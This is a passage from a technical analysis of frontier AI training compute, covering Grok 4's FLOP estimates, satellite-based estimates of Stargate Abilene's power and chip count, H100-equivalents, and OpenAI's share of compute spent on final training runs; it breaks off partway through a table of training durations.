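A literal tenfold increase over Grok 3's compute doesn't fit the hardware. Ten times Grok 3's 200 million GPU-hours is 2 billion, but 200,000 GPUs could supply only about 680 million in the 142 days between the Grok 3 and Grok 4 launches, or fewer if the cluster was still growing until May. Even if Grok 3's total was only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI would have had to run every chip at more than 60% of its FP8 peak to get ten times that from 680 million GPU-hours.

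The second tenfold increase was more likely in reinforcement learning alone. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on that stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. A tenfold increase in pretraining followed by a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning doesn't multiply the total by a hundred. If pretraining took the same number of GPU-hours for both models, and reinforcement learning took a tenth of that number for Grok 3 and an equal number for Grok 4, the total grew from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining figure, a factor of about 1.8.

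xAI also credits new infrastructure and algorithms with making its training six times as compute-efficient. That could mean more FLOP from each GPU-hour, or more learning from each FLOP, and only the first changes a compute estimate. If xAI counted the efficiency gain as part of its tenfold increase, the chips did only about 1.7 times as much work.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million H100-hours. It derived the hours from what it knew about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled it up, and it warns that xAI's statements are often vague and the uncertainty is significant. Those hours could have delivered 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the BF16 peak, so the estimate implies 57% of that peak, or 29% of the FP8 peak. These figures are slightly more plausible than the 65% and 32% for Grok 3, but they are still high, particularly for a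 model that spent so much of its training on reinforcement learning.

### Why reinforcement learning breaks the conversion

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens together and use each parameter it reads from memory for all of them. A model writing an answer has to produce tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read the parameters again for every token.

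The H200 can read 4.8 trillion bytes per second from its memory, according to the specifications in Buntz. In BF16, each parameter takes two bytes and needs two operations per token, so a chip generating one answer at a time can do at most 4.8 trillion FLOP/s, about 0.5% of its peak. It would have to generate about 200 answers at once to keep its arithmetic units busy.

Developers generate many answers at once, but memory limits how many. The chips must store intermediate results for each answer, which grow with its length, and reasoning models often generate 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per answer. Mixture-of-experts models need even more simultaneous answers to run efficiently, because each token uses only a few of the experts, but the chips must still read the others for the rest of the batch.

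xAI charged $3 per million tokens that Grok 3 or Grok 4 read and $15 per million that it wrote. Both kinds of token take about the same number of operations, but a provider pays for GPU time even when the chips aren't doing arithmetic. Forum analysts therefore suggested that writing uses the chips about a fifth as efficiently as reading, which is much closer to pretraining. Prices reflect competition and profit margins as well as costs, so the true efficiency ratio could easily be three or eight instead of five.

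In reinforcement learning, the model also trains on the answers it has written once the program has scored them, and this step resembles pretraining. Writing a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. At a fifth of pretraining's efficiency, the two writing operations take as long as ten would in pretraining. The whole cycle therefore performs eight operations in the time pretraining would perform sixteen, so each GPU-hour yields half as many FLOP. It yields fewer if the developer discards many of the answers without training on them.

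The phrase "at pretraining scale" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean equal FLOP, but a company that plans its work in chips and weeks would more naturally mean equal GPU-time. The next table assumes equal GPU-time. It also assumes that Grok 4's pretraining stage was as large as Grok 3's, which forum analysts inferred from a slide at the launch and from the two models' identical prices.

| FLOP per GPU-hour in reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Grok 4 total if pretraining took 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4 total if pretraining took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
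|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 9.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Half (trains on every answer) | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²⁶ |
| A fifth (nearly all the time goes on writing) | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP falls in the middle of the first column and below every value in the second. So if Grok 3's pretraining took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, either xAI used much less GPU-time on reinforcement learning than on pretraining or the Grok 4 estimate is too low. Starting from the lower Grok 3 total, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a sensible figure for Grok 4, and a plausible range is about 3.5 to 6 × 10²⁶.

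Grok 4's GPU-hours are less certain than its FLOP. If pretraining and reinforcement learning took equal GPU time, Grok 4 would have used 400 million GPU-hours instead of the 246 million Epoch AI estimates. An outsider who knew the 400 million figure and assumed Grok 3's 42% utilization throughout would estimate 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That estimate would be two-thirds too high if nearly all the reinforcement learning time went to generating text.

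A site can be fully occupied with reinforcement learning for months and deliver far less compute than a pretraining run of the same length. The published utilisation figures for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and the other reference runs come almost entirely from pretraining, so an analyst who applies them to a site running mostly reinforcement learning will probably overestimate its training compute, perhaps by a factor of two. Newer hardware could narrow the gap. Nvidia's GB200 racks, for example, link 72 GPUs closely enough to share one large model, which leaves more memory for the answers being generated.

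### The energy estimate for Grok 4

Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 GWh of electricity. The calculation starts with the 700 watts that an H100 draws at most. A factor of 2.03 adds the rest of the server and the network, and another of 1.2 adds cooling and losses in the power supply. Epoch AI then takes three-quarters of the result, since clusters in training typically draw about that share of their peak power:

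246 × 10⁶ hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 = 315 GWh,

which matches Epoch AI's figure apart from rounding.

Although the site could have supplied 310 GWh, this energy figure is not independent support for the compute estimate, because Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying the same 246 million H100-hours by 1.28 kWh each. If Epoch AI had started from 400 million H100-hours, the same method would have given about 510 GWh, with no sign of an error.

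Epoch AI's other figures for Grok 4 also depend on the estimate of 246 million H100-hours. It calculates the cost once from rental prices and once from the purchase price of the chips plus electricity, and both methods give $490 million. This agreement is evidence that rental prices were in line with the cost of owning the hardware, but it doesn't confirm the number of H100-hours, because both methods assume it. Epoch AI gets its estimates of 750 million litres of water and 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide by multiplying the 310 GWh by further constants.

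According to Buntz, Musk put the site's power draw at about 0.25 gigawatts when it had roughly 200,000 GPUs, or 1.25 kW per GPU. This is a separate check on part of the energy calculation. Epoch AI's constants give an average of 1.28 kW per GPU, so the constants seem about right for Colossus.

Checking the hours independently would require a meter reading or fuel records for the gas turbines that supplied the site, and even those would cover every job on the cluster. At 0.25 gigawatts, Colossus would use 310 GWh in 52 days, and it could have used about 850 GWh in the 142 days between the two launches. A reading that large would fit almost any published claim about Grok 4. It would also be a poor measure of FLOP, since chips waiting for memory still draw a good deal of power.

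### The largest known run

As of late September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The record was then more than a year old, although Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year.

"Known" here means that Epoch AI had enough public information to make an estimate, and developers have probably trained larger models since. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The hardware for a larger run exists. Epoch AI lists a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If its chips achieved the same fraction of their peak performance as Epoch AI assumes for Grok 4, the site could repeat Grok 4's training run in 15 days.

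xAI has a newer site too. It began work on Colossus 2, also in Memphis, in March 2025. By late August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had counted 119 chillers there in aerial pictures, enough cooling for about 110,000 GB200s, and they expected xAI to be training large models at the site early in 2026. Musk's plan for the first batch was 550,000 GB200s and GB300s. A run on even a fifth of those would probably exceed Grok 4, but Epoch AI's summary credits no run on Colossus 2 with more compute.

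The larger totals in circulation are guesses by forum analysts. One analyst estimated that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from 2026, took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The estimate assumes 300 megawatts, enough for 200,000 H100s, and three months of training at 40% of peak FP8 throughput. Anthropic has confirmed none of those inputs, and 40% is twice the utilization reported for large FP8 runs. At 20%, the same chips would deliver about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4.

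## Stargate Abilene: estimating a facility from outside

Stargate Abilene is a campus of eight data-centre buildings in Texas. It is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The developer Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. An outsider estimating how much compute such a site can deliver usually has to start with the buildings.

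Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps behind its database of AI data centres, and its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* applies them to this site. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's capacity with all eight buildings running at 824 MW of IT power (the power drawn by servers, network and storage) and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

### From fans to megawatts

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and a modern AI data centre produces so much heat that its cooling equipment has to stand outdoors. Epoch AI looks for this equipment in satellite and aerial images, along with backup generators and electrical substations. If each pixel covers 30 cm or less, Epoch AI can count the fans on a cooling unit. Abilene has rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each. Epoch AI identified them as air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration machines that draw outside air over their coils, and Crusoe's *Impact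 Report 2024* confirms this.

Epoch AI estimates the cooling capacity of a unit from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Two formulas then give the power:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. It is normally a yearly average, but Epoch AI uses the ratio at full capacity, which is a little higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The 1.4 is the average of published figures of 1.44, from a survey of large data centres, and 1.35, from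 SemiAnalysis.

Companies often don't specify whether a power figure includes cooling. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that some of the published capacities for Stargate sites include it and others don't. Crusoe describes Abilene as a 1.2 GW campus, and an analyst who mistook that figure for IT power alone would overestimate the number of chips by 46%.

Permits offer a second way to estimate a site's power. Operators need air-quality permits for backup generators, and the applications list the number and size of the generators. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that this is increasingly untrue of the largest sites. At Abilene, the gas plant Crusoe planned as long-term backup had a capacity of 350 MW, less than a third of the campus's 1.2 GW.

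### Six figures for one building

Epoch AI had six sources for Abilene's facility power, with values from 139 to 190 MW per building. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others came from Epoch AI's own cooling and chip models. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. It doesn't list the six sources or say how it weighted them, but other published figures show why a value near the bottom of the range makes sense.

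Crusoe's 1.2 GW works out at 150 MW for each of the eight buildings. The two substations that Epoch AI found, one of 200 MW and one of 1 GW, also total 1.2 GW. Crusoe also reported that 206 MW would come online in 2025, when it expected to open the first two buildings. Epoch AI interprets this as IT power, or 103 MW per building, and multiplying by 1.4 gives 144 MW. The top of the range, 190 MW, is much harder to believe because a building with 103 MW of IT power would need a PUE of 1.84 to draw that much, and Crusoe designs its data centres to average 1.2 to 1.3.

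On its September 2026 earnings call, Oracle said that six of the eight buildings represented 618 MW, or 103 MW each, which matches the earlier IT figure. Crusoe and Oracle may both be quoting the capacity in their contract, so the match is good evidence of how much power the buildings can supply, but not of how much the chips draw.

### How far off the cooling model can be

Epoch AI reports that 80% of its IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a building that it estimated at 103 MW from pictures alone, that range would be 74 to 144 MW.

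A single cooling product can remove up to twice as much heat as the model predicts, or as little as half, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases it compared the model's results with reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of those values. However, Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so the model may be less accurate at a new site.

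One of the near-perfect cases is a building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. It has seven evaporative cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, and a permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 212 MW. This confirms the cooling capacity but not the IT power, which Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts at 79 MW per building. The gap is a factor of 2.7, far more than heat from lights and power supplies could explain. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter equipment. Either way, someone who counted the fans correctly but had no other evidence would have greatly overestimated the number of chips.

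The worst published error came from Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI first mistook the site's air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, and the model returned 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Air carries away much less heat than evaporating water does, so a dry system needs many more fans for the same load. The site has 172 fans, each 20 feet across, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the operating part of the site at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the mistaken figure. If all 172 fans serve that part, each handles about 2 MW of IT load, while the Omaha towers can remove 15 MW per fan.

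Epoch AI noticed the mistake because the result was absurd. The same mistake at a site with fewer fans could have produced a believable estimate. The factor of 1.4 is therefore best taken as the error when the analyst has identified the cooling type correctly.

The model doesn't work for some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Because of such limits, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz objected in 2024 that chip type, chip count and power consumption are all hard to extract from satellite pictures. In response, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concedes that a satellite cannot see GPUs, but argues that pictures can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Its author had contributed to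 Epoch AI's database, so the study isn't an independent assessment of the method. The Abilene evidence fits both positions, since the pictures established the cooling type and the state of construction, but the most precise numbers came from the companies.

### From megawatts to chips

If the type of chip is known, Epoch AI calculates the number of chips from IT power:

**chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)**

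Server overhead covers the processors, memory and links that share a server with the GPUs. IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. Epoch AI estimates server overhead at 1.53 and IT overhead at 1.14, based on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, and on a reference design for clusters of those racks. Together they bring the power needed per GPU to 1.74 times the power of the chip alone.

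We can test these factors on the 100,000-H100 cluster because its power and chip count are both available. Patel and Nishball estimate its IT power at about 150 MW. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, its share of the rest of the server draws another 575, and they add about 10% for other equipment.

| Method | kW per H100 | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Nishball's components | 1.40 | 140 MW |
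| The same server, with Epoch AI's IT overhead of 1.14 | 1.45 | 145 MW |
| 700 watts × 1.74, the GB200 factor | 1.22 | 122 MW |

The first two results are close to 150 MW. The third is about a fifth too low because an H100 server uses a larger share of its power on things other than GPUs than a GB200 rack does. Using the same figure to estimate chips from power, dividing 150 MW by 1.22 kW gives 123,000 chips, which is 23% too many. Epoch AI avoids this error for Nvidia chips by calculating each model's server overhead from its data sheet, but it applies the GB200's factor of 1.74 to other companies' servers, so its chip counts for Google and Amazon sites could be off by a similar amount.

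The formula also needs a site's power capacity, not its average consumption. Epoch AI says data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, so using average consumption in the formula would underestimate the number of chips.

Epoch AI takes its chip count for Abilene from Crusoe, which reports that each building can operate up to "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Read literally, that means 50,000 racks, or 3.6 million GPUs. It could also mean 100,000 GPUs, since each GB200 module has two GPUs. Crusoe announced up to 100,000 GPUs per building in 2024, according to insideHPC's *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center, Then Expand at 1.2 GW* (2024). Epoch AI has found that such phrases usually mean individual GPUs, so it uses 50,000.

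The power figures are also more consistent with 50,000 GPUs than with 100,000. In technical notes on Fairwater, Lockwood lists the GB200 racks there at 140 kW each, or 1.94 kW per GPU. IT overhead raises this to 2.22 kW per GPU, so 103 MW could run about 46,000 GPUs, which is within 8% of 50,000.

Oracle's delivery figures are better evidence because they are counts of hardware. The company said it delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in the quarter ending in August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. The two quarters total about 200,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that four buildings opened in roughly the same period, which again gives 50,000 per building.

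Without these disclosures, the choice among the six power sources would have mattered more. Dividing the power per building by a PUE of 1.4 and then by 2.22 kW per GPU gives 45,000 GPUs for the lowest estimate, 47,000 for Epoch AI's preferred 147 MW, and 61,000 for the highest. With the disclosures, a change in the power estimate hardly affects the compute estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), an earlier version of the page on the site, put four buildings at 421 MW and the current version puts them at 412 MW, but both give 509,000 H100-equivalents.

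### When the chips start work

Opening dates are hard to judge from above, and they determine how many days of computing an estimate can include. On 24 March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, but fewer cars stood beside them than beside Buildings 1 and 2. In its April report on Stargate, Epoch AI counted all four as probably operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI has since changed its opening date for Buildings 3 and 4 to 23 May.

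Anyone using the April report would have estimated twice as many working chips as the site had. The date for the last two buildings, 1 November 2026, is even less certain, because Epoch AI estimated it by assuming that Building 8 would take as long to finish as Building 3 had from a similar stage.

### One building for 100 days

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents (H100e) with the formula

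**H100e = chips × 8-bit peak per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)**

where the last number is the H100's own dense 8-bit peak in operations per second. Epoch AI's total for Abilene implies about 5.04 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each GPU. For one building the result is

50,000 × 5.04 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = 127,000 H100e.

To apply the whole-run utilisation of 35% measured on Llama 3.1, the calculation has to go back to the BF16 peak. If these GPUs, like the H100, are half as fast in BF16 as in 8-bit formats, the building peaks at 1.26 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in BF16. Over 100 days it delivers

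1.26 × 10²⁰ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

provided that every chip works on the same run for the whole period. That is about a quarter more than the estimate for 100,000 H100s, from half as many chips and about two-thirds of the power.

Epoch AI's figures give only the 8-bit speed, so it is easy to overestimate here. Multiplying that speed by 35% gives 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, exactly twice as much and far more than the public FP8 runs support.

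| Peak | Utilisation | FLOP from one building in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 35%, Llama 3.1 on H100s | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit | 35%, a mismatch | 7.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit | 20%, central estimate for FP8 runs on H100s | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| BF16 | 20%, central estimate for the B300 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

The last row matters because the chips at Abilene are not H100s. Epoch AI believes they are B200s and B300s, and the B300 utilization range of 13% to 30% gives 1.4 to 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the building. The estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP assumes that OpenAI uses these newer chips as efficiently as Meta used its H100s.

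### Why there is no fixed rate of compute per megawatt

A site's megawatts can't be reliably converted to H100e with a standard multiplier, because the ratio depends on which chips the site holds. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, or 840 per megawatt, but the ratio varies greatly among its three buildings. All three have the same IT power, but Google opened them at different times, and Epoch AI assumes that each holds the TPUs (Google's own AI chips) that were current when it opened.

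| Omaha building | Opening | IT power | H100e added | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 506 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 608 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,405 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,848 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,076 |

The five buildings would look similar in a satellite picture, but the third has 2.8 times as much compute as the first on the same power, and the fifth would have ten times as much.

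These figures come from a model, and nobody outside Google has counted the chips. When Epoch AI lacks hardware details for a site, it infers the chips from estimates of what the owner had bought by then, allowing one quarter between sale and installation. For some companies, those purchase estimates depend on the data-centre database, and Epoch AI says it uses only the independent portions to avoid circularity. The Omaha tally also holds the first building at 40,000 H100e permanently. If Google replaced the chips inside, the site's compute could more than double with no visible change.

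The ratio varies just as much between sites.

| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, as described in 2024 | 150 MW | 100,000 | 667 |
| Amazon's New Carlisle site, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas (projected) | 1,400 MW | 3,623,000 | 2,588 |

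Scaling from the H100 cluster by power alone would put Abilene at about 550,000 H100e, a little over half of Epoch AI's figure. Applying Abilene's ratio of compute to power to Omaha would overestimate Omaha's compute by 47%. New Carlisle draws more power than any other site in the database, but Abilene has a quarter more compute.

Knowing the chip generation narrows the range of estimates but still leaves some uncertainty. In *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, Epoch AI expects that site to use Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Abilene's, and to provide 2,588 H100e per megawatt. In *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, it expects a Microsoft site next to Stargate Abilene to use Rubin chips too, but to provide 2,204 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's projections also change quickly. In April 2026 it expected 4.2 million H100e at Shackelford, and by July it expected 3.6 million.

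Revisions also affect existing sites. Epoch AI once listed xAI's Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW but has since cut the figure to 946 MW. A facility estimate should therefore include the date of the data version it used.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100e measures only peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI chose 8-bit because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. The unit works reasonably well for comparing how much hardware companies own, but it can produce a misleading estimate of a training run even when every chip count is right.

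The first problem is that the ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed varies between chips. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100e, but its chips are four times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit formats, where an H100 is only twice as fast. In BF16 at 35% utilisation, that site delivers 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, half as much as 100,000 H100s. Chip designers have a reason to raise this ratio, since running finished models needs less precision than training does. H100e is also based on a chip's highest 8-bit rate, whether for floating-point numbers or integers, so the figure can reflect integer arithmetic that most training doesn't use.

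Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts Abilene's computing power at more than 250 times that of the cluster that trained GPT-4, but the comparison mixes number formats. A footnote divides Abilene's peak 8-bit rate, 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, by the peak 16-bit rate of 25,000 A100s, 7.5 × 10¹⁸. Using 16-bit rates for both lowers the ratio to about 130.

The unit also leaves out memory, so an H200 counts as exactly one H100 even for reinforcement learning, where its faster memory helps. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives an extreme example, in which 100,000 H100e equal roughly 5 to 10 million iPhone 16s by peak arithmetic. Phones wired together couldn't reach that performance, because they lack the memory bandwidth and the fast connections that let thousands of H100s work on one model.

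A single training run may also be unable to use a site's total compute. Epoch AI adds up all the buildings at a site, which can be several kilometres apart, and notes that they may not be networked together. When Crusoe announced Abilene, it promised a single network within each building. The 127,000 H100e in one building are therefore a safer basis for estimating a single run than the 1,019,000 on the campus, unless there is evidence that OpenAI has linked the buildings for training.

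## OpenAI's compute: how much of a facility goes into one run

Multiplying a site's chips by days and utilisation gives the compute of a training run only if every chip works on that run throughout. Someone who has counted the GPUs at Stargate Abilene still doesn't know how many of them OpenAI uses for one model, or for how long. Outsiders know more about OpenAI's compute than about any other developer's, and the figures suggest that one run can occupy half of the company's chips or less than a tenth.

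### What OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs that directly produced its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

The $5 billion comes from documents OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which journalists saw. They list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research computing, "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research bill for 2024 $2 billion. The documents don't explain how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI adds the two together. The figures for the last quarter of 2024 are projections, because the documents were written before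 it began.

For the final runs, Epoch AI took the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the cost. Epoch AI had better evidence about its hardware than about its FLOP, so it multiplied three ranges, each running from a 10th to a 90th percentile:

- 40,000 to 100,000 H100s
- 90 to 165 days
- $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour

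The geometric midpoints for GPT-4.5 are about 63,000 chips and 122 days, or 185 million GPU-hours, at a cost of about $390 million. The run cost $130 million with all three inputs at the low end and $1.2 billion with all three at the high end. That is between 3% and 24% of the research and development budget, so most of the money went to other work even at the high end. The other models were much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which comes to roughly $40 million at 35% utilisation.

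Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
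| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, and the cost of the largest of these is very uncertain. Denain and Wu assumed an MFU of 15% to 35% for pretraining when they converted the Chinese models' FLOP into dollars, so the shares can't be used as evidence about utilisation.

They also warn that a run's share of spending can differ from its share of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers debug. If OpenAI's experiments reached half the utilisation of its final runs, final runs that took 10% of the spending would have used about 18% of the FLOP.

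Some of the "experiments" were themselves large training runs. A member of the GPT-4.5 team said that OpenAI did "a number of very large de-risking runs", according to Lockwood's notes *GPT 4.5*. A site could therefore be occupied for weeks by a large run that never appears in any list of models.

### 1.7 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1,743,000 H100e in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1,251,000 to 2,185,000. Epoch AI took the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of each of three successive years and converted it to H100e using Nvidia's chip specifications and an assumed mix of chip generations.

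| End of year | Power capacity | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions a check based on press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 910,000 H100s for the year. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady rate between the two year-end figures, it averaged about 900,000 H100e, so the estimates based on spending and on power agree well.

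The spending and capacity estimates don't agree for 2024. The $6.8 billion in Epoch AI's breakdown would have been enough to rent 390,000 H100s all year at $2 per hour, but average capacity was about 214,000. Either OpenAI paid around $3.60 per hour or one of the estimates is off. The mismatch affects the 10% share for final runs, because Epoch AI priced GPT-4.5 at $1.50 to $3 per hour and compared it with what OpenAI reportedly paid in total. If all compute were priced at $3.60 per hour, final runs would make up about 16% of the research and development budget.

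Inference has used a growing share of the fleet. It accounted for about a quarter of the spending in the 2024 breakdown and, on Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The total excludes the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks would add about 25%, or 50% at most.

The run share in the facility formula is the fraction of chips a run uses while it is training, which is different from these yearly shares. GPT-4.5's 185 million GPU-hours were about 10% of what OpenAI's fleet could have supplied in 2024. But Epoch AI thinks the run probably lasted from May to September, when OpenAI had about 200,000 H100e, so GPT-4.5 occupied between a fifth and a half of the company's chips during training. Multiplying the fleet by 10% and then by the length of the run would give too low an estimate, because the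 10% already reflects that the run lasted only part of the year.

The share of a single site used for one run could be even higher, but GPT-4.5 can't be used to measure it. Epoch AI based the run's chip count on the size of Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, which it had studied in satellite images. Dividing that chip count by the site's size would therefore give a share close to whatever Epoch AI assumed.

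### More hardware, less training compute

GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Every earlier numbered GPT had used more than the one before.

The explanation is post-training. Until 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then researchers found ways to scale up the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pretraining, with the same $2 million of post-training.

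OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. New post-training methods need a lot of trial and error, each trial takes more compute on a larger model, and good training tasks take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

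The evidence for this is indirect, since Epoch AI had no exact compute figure for either model, and the estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, some of the larger model's compute arguably counts toward GPT-5's total as well.

If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily between the year-end estimates, it had about 390,000 H100e at the start of 2025 and 820,000 by the middle, compared with 200,000 while it was training GPT-4.5. An analyst who scaled from capacity and kept utilisation, duration and run share the same would have predicted that GPT-5 took two to four times as much compute as GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, that prediction would have been too high by more than a factor of two to four, even if the chip counts were exact.

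OpenAI used the extra chips for other work. Its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Much of the remaining compute went to serving users.

Extrapolating from earlier models would have given a worse estimate. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the size GPT-5 should have reached as a million repeats of GPT-2's training. A hundred times SemiAnalysis's figure for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would take around 700,000 H100s running for 100 days at 35% utilisation, which is nearly all the computing capacity OpenAI had in mid-2025, including the chips serving ChatGPT.

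Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. It reasoned that developers were scaling up post-training so fast that it would soon be as large as pretraining, and that any further increase would then have to raise total training compute. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but in late September 2026 Epoch AI still knew of no run larger than Grok 4, so it is not clear whether the prediction came true.

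### How long a run lasts

Epoch AI lists training times for six language models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and they are strikingly similar.

| Model | Released | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 104 days |
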